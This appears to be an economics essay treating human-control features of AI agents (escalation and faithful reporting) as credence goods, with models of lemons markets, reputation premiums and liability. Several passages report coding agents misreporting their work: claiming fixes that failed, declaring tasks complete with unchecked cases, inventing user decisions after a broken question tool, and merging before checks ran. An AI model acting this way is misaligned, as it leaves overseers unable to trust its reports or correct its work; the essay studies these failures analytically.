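# Human-control features in AI products as credence goods

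## Human-control features and the qualities buyers cannot check

A human-control feature is a property of an AI product that lets people notice, correct or stop what the product does. Examples include an approval prompt that appears before a payment goes out, and the tendency of an agent (an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) to stop and ask when its instructions do not cover a situation. Vendors offer such features alongside speed and a low price, and buyers have to decide what the features are worth. Buyers cannot learn from a demonstration whether an agent will ask when it should, and they may not learn it from months of use either. Economists call a good a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with car repair and medical treatment. If human-control features are credence goods, competition may supply too little of them, and people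 disagree about whether reputation, outside certification, warranties or legal rules would solve this problem.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. A user's program kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and assured the user that they would exist before anything tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user complained. The code was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

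This buyer could have known nothing relevant before paying, and little more after reading the report, since the edit was real and the explanation sounded right. A programmer could have found the fault by reading the routine, but people delegate such work largely to avoid reading it line by line. The restart revealed the problem, and the buyer was lucky that this check was easy and the failure obvious.

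In another case from the same paper, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, the structures that speed up lookups. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for any table whose key already combined several columns, its code stopped before checking the indexes. A missing index usually slows a database without breaking it, so the owner might notice months later, blame extra traffic, or never wonder about it at all. A later reading of the source code, not luck, exposed the fault.

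Yang and colleagues use the term "unfaithful reporting" for false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. They found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. A user had challenged each of these 339 claims and the agent had then conceded, so they provide little evidence about the kinds of false claim that users miss.

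A cruder offence, disabling a failing test and announcing success, looks much rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 13 confirmed over-claims in a test of four coding agents, including two where the agent claimed completion but its work passed none of the hidden tests. But across 504 steps of work, 445 of which involved edits to test files, no agent added a marker telling the software to skip a test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 agent configurations working in small repositories, each with a planted shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. These figures are compatible with the 37%, because that measure catches even one unsupported sentence in a long report on messy real work, while the others test for something closer to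 cheating in a small, tidy exercise.

### A feature's presence and its quality

The two control features that matter most here are honest escalation and faithful reporting. Honest escalation means handing a decision to a person when the AI system is unsure or lacks the ability or authority to make it. Faithful reporting means giving a true and complete account of what the system did, including failures and shortcuts. Neither is the same as doing the task well. An agent can report a failure accurately or misdescribe a success, so Yang and colleagues treat task success and faithful reporting as separate properties.

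Both features have a part that buyers can see and a part that makes the feature effective. Anyone can check whether a product has an approval button, but it is harder to check whether the agent asks for approval of the right decisions. If an agent requests approval for every file it opens and then deletes a customer table without asking, a sales brochure can still list approval as a feature.

The gap between having a control feature and giving the user control can be wide. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a planning session meant to interview the user and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The agent called its tool for asking the user questions sixteen times, but the tool was broken and returned an empty acknowledgement each time. The agent carried on as though the user had chosen, wrote up a dozen specific product decisions,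 and committed the file to the project. The user found out because an interview had been promised and no questions had come. When pressed, the agent conceded that the file "documents decisions you never made." Someone inspecting the product beforehand would have concluded that it asks the user, and a count of calls to the question tool would have suggested that it did so often.

That case was flagrant. In the same analysis, a language model working from a written rubric judged that 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions involved severe overselling, meaning overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences. In most tasks, though, users don't expect an interview, so nothing alerts them when a question is never asked.

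Testing shows the same split between what is visible and what is useful. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026), a developer, describes an agent that wrote 154 tests, none of which covered the core function of his site. He also caught the agent merging its changes before the automatic checks had run. The project's protection rules did not stop it because there were no checks yet to block on when it merged. He discovered this from a list of merged changes that showed neither passed nor failed checks. The number of tests and the existence of the protection rules were easy to see, but they were poor guides to how much checking had taken place.

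### Search, experience and credence goods

The economics of such hidden qualities starts with Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 sorted goods by when the buyer learns how good they are. His 1974 paper *Advertising as Information* restates the distinction. Buyers can inspect a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before purchase. They learn about an experience quality, such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using the product. Because a tin of tuna is cheap, a buyer can try one and switch brands if disappointed.

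*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the category of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. Car repair is the classic example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who still worries, after paying for the repair, that the mechanic may have charged for work he never did or done work the car never needed.

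A car that brakes properly after a repair is no evidence that it needed the repair. Emons explains in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out. Pain in a wisdom tooth likewise does not prove that the dentist neglected anything, because the tooth may have been perfectly sound at the last check-up.

A buyer also can't tell from the outcome whether an agent was right to escalate. If the agent asks permission, the person says yes and all goes well, the question may have been necessary or unnecessary, because the outcome is the same either way. If the agent goes ahead alone and something breaks, a better agent might have stopped to ask, or the information available at the time may have given no reason to.

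The term "credence good" covers two different problems, both of which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces to Darby and Karni. In the first, buyers such as patients and motorists do not know what they need, though they can tell afterwards whether things have improved. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, like a shopper who pays extra for organic vegetables. Honest escalation resembles the first problem, because buyers seldom know when the agent should have asked a question. Faithful reporting is closer to the second, because buyers want a true report but cannot tell it from a false one by reading it. Better records of what an agent did help a great deal with the second problem but only partly with the first.

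### Sorting the features

The table applies the classes to particular qualities of an AI product. The same product will usually appear in several rows.

| Quality of the product | When a typical buyer can judge it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| It has an approval button | Before purchase, from a demonstration | Search |
| The buyer can choose which actions need approval | Before purchase, from the settings or a trial | Search |
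| Its interruptions are tolerable | After some days of use | Experience |
| The stop control halts work promptly | The first time someone presses it | Experience |
| It escalates correctly in rare, costly cases | After harm, if ever | Largely credence |
| Its reports are true and complete | Only by checking them against records | Largely credence |
| The vendor tested these features thoroughly before release | Not from outside the firm | Credence |

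Interruptions and correct escalation belong to different classes, although both depend on when the agent asks questions. A buyer notices needless questions within the first week. A question that the agent should have asked but didn't causes no trouble that week, and the buyer may never discover the omission. So a vendor that tunes its product to users' complaints will hear a lot about needless questions and very little about missing ones.

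*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar distinction for AI services in general. Users can observe price, interface and rough speed, but they often cannot verify reliability, even after use, because a program may fail only in unusual cases and a fluent answer may contain invented citations. The paper concerns errors in answers more than control features, but the same reasoning applies to both.

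### Where the label fits badly

The table includes the word "largely" because these classes depend on the buyer's situation as much as on the product. Yang and colleagues could classify reports as faithful or unfaithful because the agents had left records of their commands and results, and a buyer with the same records could do the same. For a firm that audits its logs every week, faithful reporting becomes an experience quality, though an expensive one to check. A shopkeeper who uses the same agent to build a website, and cannot read code, must still take the report on trust.

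Auditing may also get cheaper. Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector that compares a report with the preceding records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected, about one in seven, because the records did not show the state of the work in question, even though someone had already pointed to the doubtful sentence.

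Logs are less useful for checking escalation. They record that an agent changed a price list without asking, but not whether it had grounds for doubt at the time or what the owner would have said if asked. The owner can still learn by looking at the change and deciding that a question would have been welcome, but someone has to find that change among thousands of actions that needed no question.

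Some failures come to light only years later, and a quality that buyers discover that slowly is better described as a slow experience good than as a credence good. Ang (2011), in *The impact of the passage of time on consumer evaluation*, defines credence qualities as those that consumers cannot determine immediately after use, which allows for them to find out eventually. Late discovery may not help the buyer, however. If the vendor has replaced the model twice since the failure, the buyer has learned about a product that is no longer on sale.

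Others may be able to learn what one buyer cannot. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser definition of credence attributes, under which outsiders can identify them after repeated observation or at great cost. A single customer sees too few rare cases to spot a trend, but an organisation that pools thousands of them might. The paper reserves the name "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that no outsider can identify without inside information, such as how extensively a firm tested its system. The quality in the last row of the table is a Potemkin attribute. Under the looser definition, the qualities in the escalation and reporting rows are difficult and costly to learn about, which is probably more accurate than saying that buyers cannot learn about them at all.

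### What counts as too little

Underprovision means that vendors supply less of a quality than buyers, or society, would choose if they could see it. The benchmark is therefore the informed buyer's choice, which can be well below the technical maximum. An agent that checked every step with its user would be very safe but nearly useless, and a buyer with perfect information would reject it. Someone using an agent to sort holiday photographs might sensibly pay for almost no escalation.

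Zhang and colleagues' model makes the benchmark easy to state. Let v be the value to a user of a more reliable system and ℓ the cost to that user of its being slower. If only a fraction λ of users can recognise the gain in reliability, the average perceived advantage of the better system is

λv − ℓ,

whereas its true advantage is v − ℓ. Take some invented numbers: v is 10, ℓ is 2, and the better system costs 3 more per user to run. Informed buyers would value the improvement at 8 and gladly cover the 3. If only three users in ten can recognise the gain, the perceived advantage averages 1, and the extra cost looks like a waste. The shortfall comes from what buyers can see, since their tastes are the same in both cases.

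Averaging hides the fact that the three informed users still want the better system. A vendor might build a separate product for them if together they can pay its fixed costs. Zhang and colleagues allow for this kind of split market. In their account, a "quality trap" exists when people would be better off with one high-quality and one low-quality provider, but the market settles on low quality from both. Cheap agents with weak control features therefore don't prove underprovision on their own, because some buyers may have looked at the alternatives and preferred the cheap agents.

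George Akerlof argued that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones pay an average price, which drives the good products out of the market. This is one reason to expect a shortfall in human-control features. Another is that the harm may fall on somebody other than the buyer. A fully informed firm might still choose an agent that seldom asks for approval if customers or strangers bear the harm from its mistakes. The firm would then have as much control as it wants, but less than society would choose. Better information fixes only the first kind of shortfall, so it matters which kind a proposed remedy is meant to address.

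## The case that competition supplies too little human control

Akerlof's argument about used cars also applies to AI agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents with sound escalation are worth $100 to a buyer and cost $85 to supply, that agents without it are worth $60 and cost $50, and that each kind makes up half of those on sale. Informed buyers would choose the sound agent, which creates $15 of value above its cost, against $10 for the other. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $80. At that price a vendor loses $5 on every sound agent and earns $30 on every unsound one. Vendors stop selling sound agents, buyers learn to expect unsound ones, and the price falls to between $50 and $60.

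This can happen without any vendor lying, and $80 was a sensible offer. But if more than five-eighths of the agents were sound, the average value would exceed $85 and the sound ones could stay on the market.

That protection is weak when vendors choose their quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes cars that already exist, whose owners decide only whether to sell, whereas an AI vendor can redesign its product. If 100 vendors of equal size all sell sound agents at $90, a vendor that drops careful escalation saves $35 per customer, while the average value of the agents on sale falls by 40 cents. The other 99 vendors have the same incentive. Akerlof noted that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers whose average improves, with very little going to the seller who supplied it.

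With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of those cars are withdrawn, and the average falls to about 0.56 in value to a buyer. At every price, the cars on offer are worth only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so none sell. Akerlof counted this lost honest business as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

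The milder outcome, in which trade continues but the better product is missing or rare, is more plausible for this market than complete collapse, because AI agents do sell.

The lemons argument also depends on whether AI vendors know the quality of what they sell. A car's owner has driven it for years, but a vendor may have little idea how its agent will behave in a situation that arises once in 50,000 tasks. Akerlof notes that if buyers and sellers hold the same estimates of quality, trade goes ahead at prices that reflect those estimates. Shared ignorance therefore removes the reason for good products to leave the market, but it does not give vendors a reason to improve them. A vendor that spends heavily on testing escalation will struggle to recover the money if it cannot show buyers the result. Because a vendor always knows how much testing it did, even when it does not know how the agent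 will act, the lemons argument is more convincing about the effort vendors put into control features than about how well those features work.

### Costs that show and benefits that do not

In the car market, the good car and the lemon look the same. A control feature can make the better product look worse.

Suppose a manager tries two agents for a week, gives each 100 tasks, and each properly completes 90. The first stops to ask 20 questions and reports ten tasks as unfinished. The second asks no questions and reports 98 tasks as done, eight of them falsely. To the manager, the second agent looks faster and more capable, and her staff prefer it because it doesn't interrupt them. She will discover the first agent's advantage only if she rechecks the work or one of the eight tasks causes trouble that someone traces to the second agent.

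Interruptions take up staff time immediately, delays are easy to measure, and tasks reported as unfinished lower the completion rate that vendors advertise. A well-judged question usually helps by preventing a mistake, such as an agent deleting a customer table, and nobody records mistakes that didn't happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that stronger competition may improve speed, convenience and price while reliability lags. They add that in many organisations, different people buy an AI system, use it and are harmed by its mistakes. They argue that the drawbacks of human control are easier to see than its benefits, but they do not measure this difference.

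Products could still have many visible controls despite the asymmetry. An approval prompt costs little to add and reassures some buyers, so a vendor might include plenty of prompts while spending almost nothing on teaching the agent which decisions need approval.

### A model with two vendors

Zhang and colleagues' model shows how the asymmetry affects a vendor's profits. Two vendors are at opposite ends of a line, with users at every point between them. A user's position represents the habits, saved prompts and connections to other software that make one vendor more convenient than the other. The parameter t measures how much users mind using the less convenient one.

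Each vendor first chooses low or high reliability. A reliable vendor then decides how much to spend on certification, and then both vendors set prices. As before, reliability is worth v to a user, and the slower product lowers the user's payoff by ℓ. High reliability adds c to the cost of serving each user and requires a fixed outlay F. Certification is always truthful, but only a fraction λ of users understand it.

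The average perceived advantage of the reliable product is again λv − ℓ, which the paper writes as Δ. If one vendor chooses high reliability and its rival stays low, the reliable vendor's profit before any spending on certification is

(3t + Δ − c)²/18t − F.

If both stay low, each earns t/2.

With illustrative values of t = 1, v = 3 and ℓ = c = 0.5, Δ is 0.1 if 20% of users understand certification, and the reliable vendor earns 0.38 − F. A vendor that stays low earns 0.5, so no vendor would upgrade even if the fixed outlay F were zero. If 80% of users understand certification, Δ is 1.9 and the reliable vendor earns 1.08 − F, so a vendor will upgrade if F is below 0.58.

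Subtracting t/2 from the reliable vendor's profit gives its gain from being the only one to upgrade:

(Δ − c)/3 + (Δ − c)²/18t − F.

Within the range of values the paper allows, the first two terms have a positive sum only when Δ is greater than c. The vendor therefore cannot recover any fixed outlay unless users see an advantage larger than the extra cost of serving them. With the values above, this requires a third of users to understand.

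In the formula, stronger competition corresponds to a lower t, which means that users switch vendors more easily. If Δ exceeds c, easier switching raises the reward for reliability, but if Δ is below c, no permitted value of t makes an upgrade profitable. Competition therefore rewards reliability only when enough buyers can recognise it.

When users are informed, competition can even leave both vendors worse off. If 80% of users are informed and F is 0.3, both vendors upgrade and each earns 0.2, although each would have earned 0.5 if neither had upgraded. Both upgrade because a vendor that did not would earn even less if its rival did.

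The quality trap arises because vendors' profits do not reflect the full benefit of reliability. Users who do not understand certification still make fewer costly mistakes if they happen to buy the reliable product, and that gain counts towards total welfare even though it did not influence their choice. With 20% understanding, a reliable vendor would serve 43% of users, each of whom would gain 2 after the delay and the extra serving cost. Some users would lose a little convenience by ending up with the vendor that suits them less. Overall, people would be better off with one reliable vendor whenever F is below 0.86, but neither vendor would become one.

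The same calculation for other levels of understanding, again leaving out the cost of certification, gives the following results.

| Users who understand | Reliable vendor's profit before F | Largest F at which a vendor upgrades | Largest F at which society gains from one reliable vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 | None | 0.86 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Nearly all | 1.39 | 0.89 | 1.56 |

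Users' limited understanding, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap, is only part of the explanation at these values, because a trap remains even when nearly everyone understands. If the fixed outlay F is 1.2, for example, society would gain from a reliable vendor, but no vendor would become one. Competition leaves part of the value of reliability with users, so the vendor cannot collect enough to cover the outlay. A better measure of the effect of hidden quality is how much a vendor is willing to invest, which rises from zero to 0.89 as understanding spreads.

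### Three policies in the same model

The paper uses the model to compare certification, minimum standards and liability. In the example market, 20% of users understand and F is 0.3.

Certification policy means common tests, clearer labels and outside audits that raise the share of users who understand what vendors disclose, or make it cheaper for vendors to inform them. In this market, a vendor upgrades once about 60% of users understand, so even a labelling scheme that raised the share from 20% to 50% would change neither vendor's decision. The paper therefore warns against expecting disclosure rules to replace standards or liability where few users can interpret the disclosures.

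A minimum standard bans the low-quality product, regardless of what users understand. If both vendors continue to operate, welfare changes by v − ℓ − c − 2F, which here is 1.4, so the standard raises welfare only if v − ℓ − c exceeds 2F. Someone sorting holiday photographs might value reliability at only 0.8, and the ban would then do harm even before counting the fixed outlays. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standards suit uses in which errors are harmful to almost everyone, such as medicine, and that they should differ between uses.

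The condition that both vendors continue to operate deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Under the standard, each vendor earns 0.5 − F. If F is 0.7, the ban passes the welfare test, but both vendors would lose money and one might close. Users would then face a monopoly, which the calculation does not cover.

Liability makes an unreliable product more expensive to sell, because its vendor can expect to pay for some of the harm. This reduces c, the cost disadvantage of being reliable. In the same market, a vendor would upgrade once reliability saved it about 1.2 per user in expected payments. That is 40% of v, so vendors would not have to be held liable for every failure. Users would not have to understand anything either, so liability is, according to the paper, most useful where they understand least.

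Zhang and colleagues prove that liability makes a market with two unreliable vendors harder to sustain and a market with two reliable vendors easier to sustain. It can have either effect on a market with one vendor of each kind. They acknowledge that heavy liability could discourage useful products or make systems refuse too much, and that harm can be hard to trace to a particular vendor. In an agent, the equivalent of refusing too much is asking the user about everything, which protects the vendor in court but makes the product tiresome to use. They also propose reducing liability for vendors that pass an audit. They expect liability and audits to work better together than either would alone, but do not derive this from the model.

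### Qualities that buyers never consider

Akerlof's buyers know that lemons exist, so they lower their offers. Many people buying an AI agent may never consider whether it will report its own failures, and those who do not consider this will not pay less for an agent that leaves failures unreported.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies this kind of inattention to hidden prices, such as the cost of printer ink. It cites a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. The paper explains why a rival may not win customers by telling them about such costs.

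In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who think only about the room rate also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and other extras, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the room rate down to $80. Another chain, called Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and advertises the truth about Hilton. Guests who hear this realise they can take Hilton's $80 room and avoid its extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total of $90 is still less than Transparent's $100, so they stay at Hilton. Transparent has educated Hilton's customers without winning any of them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

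The curse requires enough inattentive customers to keep the room rate low. In the general model, hidden prices can persist if the share of inattentive customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras. In this example, the threshold is $10 divided by $20, or half of all guests.

This applies to control features only by analogy, since an agent's failure to ask a question is not an overpriced extra, and careless buyers of an agent do not subsidise careful ones. Something similar can still happen when careful buyers can protect themselves cheaply. Suppose that the sound agent in the earlier example sells at its cost of $85, and the cheap one at its cost of $50. A buyer who learns that the cheap agent escalates badly might spend $20 on backups and tighter permissions, which raise its worth from $60 to $95. That leaves the buyer $25 better off, compared with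 $15 from the sound agent. The sound agent's vendor has then paid for a warning that brought it no customers, and buyers who missed the warning remain unprotected.

If the safeguards cost more than $30, the warned buyer switches to the sound agent and the warning is profitable. The analogy therefore fits some features better than others. When the work is easy to undo, backups and permissions are a cheap substitute for good escalation. Faithful reporting has no comparable substitute, because checking every claim in a report can take nearly as long as doing the task. A vendor whose agent reports truthfully therefore has more to gain from explaining why that matters, provided buyers believe it.

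Gabaix and Laibson mention other obstacles that apply almost directly to control features. A warning may make customers think about the problem only when they consider the firm that issued it. A vendor that advertises "our agent tells you when it fails" may lead people to think its agent fails often. A warning can also put customers off the whole product, and advertising costs money. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* similarly claims that a company that discloses the misuse of its AI risks its reputation and share price, while competitors that stay silent avoid that risk. It offers no evidence of how often this happens.

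Other forces counteract this undersupply. Customers learn from experience, and consumer magazines can publish comparisons that no vendor would pay for. Gabaix and Laibson expect more customers to notice a particular hidden charge over time, although firms may invent new charges in the meantime. They cite research showing that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account. But customers should learn more slowly about escalation, because a bank fee appears on a statement, while a question that an agent failed to ask does not appear anywhere.

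Suspicion reduces what people will pay and how much they buy, whereas inattentive buyers keep prices and sales healthy and are disappointed later. A thriving market for agents would therefore be evidence against Akerlof's version of the argument but consistent with the version based on inattention.

### Harm that falls on other people

So far the buyer has borne all the harm from a poor control feature. Suppose instead that part of it falls on others. Sound escalation still adds $40 to the worth of an agent, but $15 of that is losses avoided by the buyer's customers. The sound agent is now worth $85 to the buyer and costs $85. The cheap agent is worth $60 and costs $50, so a perfectly informed buyer will choose it and gain $10. Counting everyone, the sound agent is still the better choice, with a net benefit of $15 compared with $10 for the cheap one.

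A trustworthy certificate would not change this decision. The buyer would choose differently only if they were liable for the customers' losses or a rule took the cheap agent off the market. Economists call such harm an external cost, and it would exist even if buyers could easily inspect control features. Many writers on AI risk say that the market undersupplies safety without making clear whether they mean external costs or the difficulty of inspecting control features.

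*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is mostly about external costs. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden seizure of power by AI systems, partly through commercial competition. As AI systems come to make faster and better business decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight are likely to fall behind firms that hand over control, and eventually lose out. The firms that hand over control do so without wanting humanity as a whole to lose influence.

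These firms may understand their AI systems well. Each gets the speed it wants, while everyone bears the loss of human influence, and a single firm's contribution to that loss is too small to affect its decision. Better information might even speed up that loss, since a firm that could verify that an agent was dependable would have less reason to keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

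Their claim about competitive disadvantage is a prediction supported by reasoning, without measurements of how firms with strict oversight perform against others. It would be wrong in any industry where the mistakes that oversight catches would cost the firm more than the delay it causes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

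In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe AI risk as a market failure that includes both problems: firms neither measure and reduce their private costs nor put a price on the harm they do to others. They propose valuing an AI investment by its expected return minus a risk penalty. The penalty is the investor's risk aversion multiplied by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely returns vary.

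Tomei and colleagues' formula can help separate the problem of poorly informed buyers from that of harm to others. Suppose two agents each have an expected return of 100, with standard deviations of 20 and 60, and a buyer's risk aversion is 0.5. The agents are then worth 90 (100 − 0.5 × 20) and 70 (100 − 0.5 × 60) to the buyer. A buyer who wrongly believes that both have a standard deviation of 20 will see no reason to pay more for the steadier one, and accurate information would correct that mistake. But if the riskier agent's failures hurt only other people, they do not make the buyer's own returns vary, so the formula omits that risk however well informed the buyer is. Tomei and colleagues note that their expected return leaves out external effects unless someone adds them.

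They also report that uncertainty about AI risk discourages large companies from adopting AI. If so, some important buyers are more like Akerlof's suspicious buyers than the hotel guests who never thought about parking. Such buyers would pay for evidence, which makes the hidden-quality problem easier to solve for them but does not help the strangers.

### The conditions behind the argument

The hidden-quality argument holds only if good control features cost more to supply, buyers receive weak signals of quality, and informed buyers are too few to make quality profitable. The main sources mostly assume these conditions and show what follows from them.

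| Source | Quality is costly | Signals are weak | Informed buyers are few | What the source shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: there are none | Good products can leave, and trade can stop |
| Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Varied within the model | Both vendors can stay unreliable when society would gain from a reliable one |
| Gabaix and Laibson | Not needed, since the hidden attribute is a price | Assumed, with surveys on printers and bank fees | Varied within the model | Rivals can lack a reason to inform buyers |

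Kulveit and colleagues do not need the second or third condition, because external harm persists even when buyers are fully informed. Their arguments do require oversight to be costly, and they argue that it is.

The condition that human control is costly to supply seems the most secure, though it has limits. Every question takes somebody's time, and testing an agent on rare cases is expensive. But if making agents more capable also improved their judgement about when to ask, vendors would supply that judgement for other reasons. In the two-vendor model, setting ℓ, c and F to zero makes reliability profitable as soon as any users can recognise it. The argument therefore applies best to improvements that don't increase speed or completion rates, and to truthful reports of failure that make an agent look worse than its rivals.

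It is harder to assume that buyers get only weak signals of quality. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which people could regard algorithmic advice as a credence good even after repeated use, but advice is a different product from an agent's judgement about when to stop. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, assume stronger signals. In their model, firms resell AI answers and can pay to check them first. Buyers cannot see the checking, but they notice every hallucination, meaning a false answer or a false claim to have done something, and leave when one occurs. Firms therefore pay for checks if they expect enough future business, and do none if future business is worth nothing. They check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose.

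Users in that model differ from those in the two-vendor model mainly in what they notice. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* assumes that users always discover false answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers don't recognise most of the uncertified product's faults at the time of purchase. If users discovered only one false answer in ten, a firm that skipped its checks would lose far fewer customers, so it would have much less reason to pay for checks.

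The third condition may be less favourable to the argument than the two-vendor figures suggest. The profit formula uses the average opinion, but a vendor might do better by selling only to informed users. When 20% of users understand certification, they value the reliable product at 2.5 more than the cheap one, while the others value it at 0.5 less. If the rival kept its price at the 1.13 the model predicts, the reliable vendor could charge 2.63, keep every informed user and earn 0.43 before F. That is more than the 0.38 in the averaged version but still less than the 0.5 from staying low. However, the rival would no longer face competition for the remaining users and would have reason to raise its price. The reliable vendor could then charge more too, which might make reliability profitable with only a fifth of users informed.

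The number of informed buyers can also understate their influence. A few banks and hospitals that audit their agents may provide a vendor with more revenue than thousands of small firms that do not. The small firms benefit from these audits if the vendor sells everyone the same agent, but not if it sells the banks and hospitals a special version.

None of these papers documents vendors cutting the quality of control features because buyers cannot see it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) comes closer to a test. It simulates a market in which people choose among good and bad AI systems under different amounts of disclosure, but it concerns buyers' behavior. The most useful evidence about vendors would come from comparing how the same company's agents escalate and report for customers who audit them and for customers who do not.

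## The case that reputation is enough

The two-vendor model treats a sale as a single event, but real vendors hope to sell to the same customers for years. A vendor whose agent hides a failure in March may lose the renewal in April. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court would enforce any promise and that managers did not value honesty for its own sake, so only reputation could keep a seller honest.

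Klein and Leffler assume that customers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all by the next period. Even then, ordinary competition does not keep quality up, because it pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. A firm selling at cost earns nothing from future sales, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave, and it does better by cheating once. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can verify in advance. A firm will stay honest only if it gets a price above cost and expects to keep getting it. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to protection money, which customers pay so that the firm will keep its word.

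### How large the premium must be

Let p be this premium per customer per period, and let s be what the vendor saves per period by cutting quality. The interest rate per period is r. The detection probability, d, is the chance that buyers catch a vendor that cut quality and stop paying it the premium.

An honest vendor expects to collect p in every future period. That stream is worth p/r today: at 10% interest, $1 a year for ever is worth $10. A vendor that cuts quality gains s now and runs a risk d of losing the stream. Honesty therefore pays only if s is no more than d × p/r, or

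p ≥ rs/d.

The condition is the same for a vendor that plans to go on cutting until somebody catches it.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) likewise concluded that good products must sell above cost to stop sellers from cutting quality before buyers notice. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), covers imperfect detection. It divides the interest rate by the probability that buyers observe true quality, which gives the formula above. Shapiro uses a safety feature as his example of something buyers may not detect even after purchase.

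Suppose that careful escalation costs a vendor $2 per customer per year and that the interest rate is 10%.

| Chance per year that buyers catch a vendor cutting quality | Premium needed | Total extra price of the careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| 5% | $4 | $6 |
| 1% | $20 | $22 |

Buyers have to pay the premium in the last column. A buyer who values careful escalation at $10 a year will pay $6 extra for it but not $22, even though it costs only $2 to supply. Klein and Leffler allow for this outcome, in which a high enough premium would keep sellers honest but buyers prefer the cheaper product. A market that relies on reputation can then supply too little of a quality even if no seller cheats.

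Late discovery does less damage than unlikely discovery. If buyers always find out but take five years, the premium rises from $0.20 to $1.22 under Shapiro's formula for delays, because the vendor can keep the $2 five times before they find out. In a fuller version of his model, the interest rate and the speed at which customers learn matter only through their ratio. Monthly billing therefore achieves little by itself, because the interest for a month and the chance of catching the vendor in that month are both about a twelfth of their yearly values.

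Klein and Leffler explain why rivals attracted by a lasting premium don't compete it away. A newcomer can't win customers by charging less, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as a logo or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must first sell a good product at the price of a poor one, and the later premium repays that loss. In both accounts, the established seller has invested money that it will lose if customers leave. Heavy advertising can reassure buyers for the same reason, even if the advertisements contain no information about the product.

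### Why AI vendors look like good candidates

The leading AI companies have a lot to lose. Klein and Leffler include long-term supplier contracts among the assets that keep a firm honest, because the firm must keep paying even after its customers leave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud-computing agreements, most of them noncancelable. But only the part Anthropic could not recover gives it a reason to stay honest, and while computing power is scarce, it might be able to pass much of the capacity on to others.

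Future sales may be worth even more if the firm is growing. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Such growth strengthens the argument, because a growing firm has more future business to lose for each dollar it can save by cheating today. Klein and Leffler note that such firms need a smaller premium. If sales grow by 5% a year, the $4 premium in the table falls to about $1.90.

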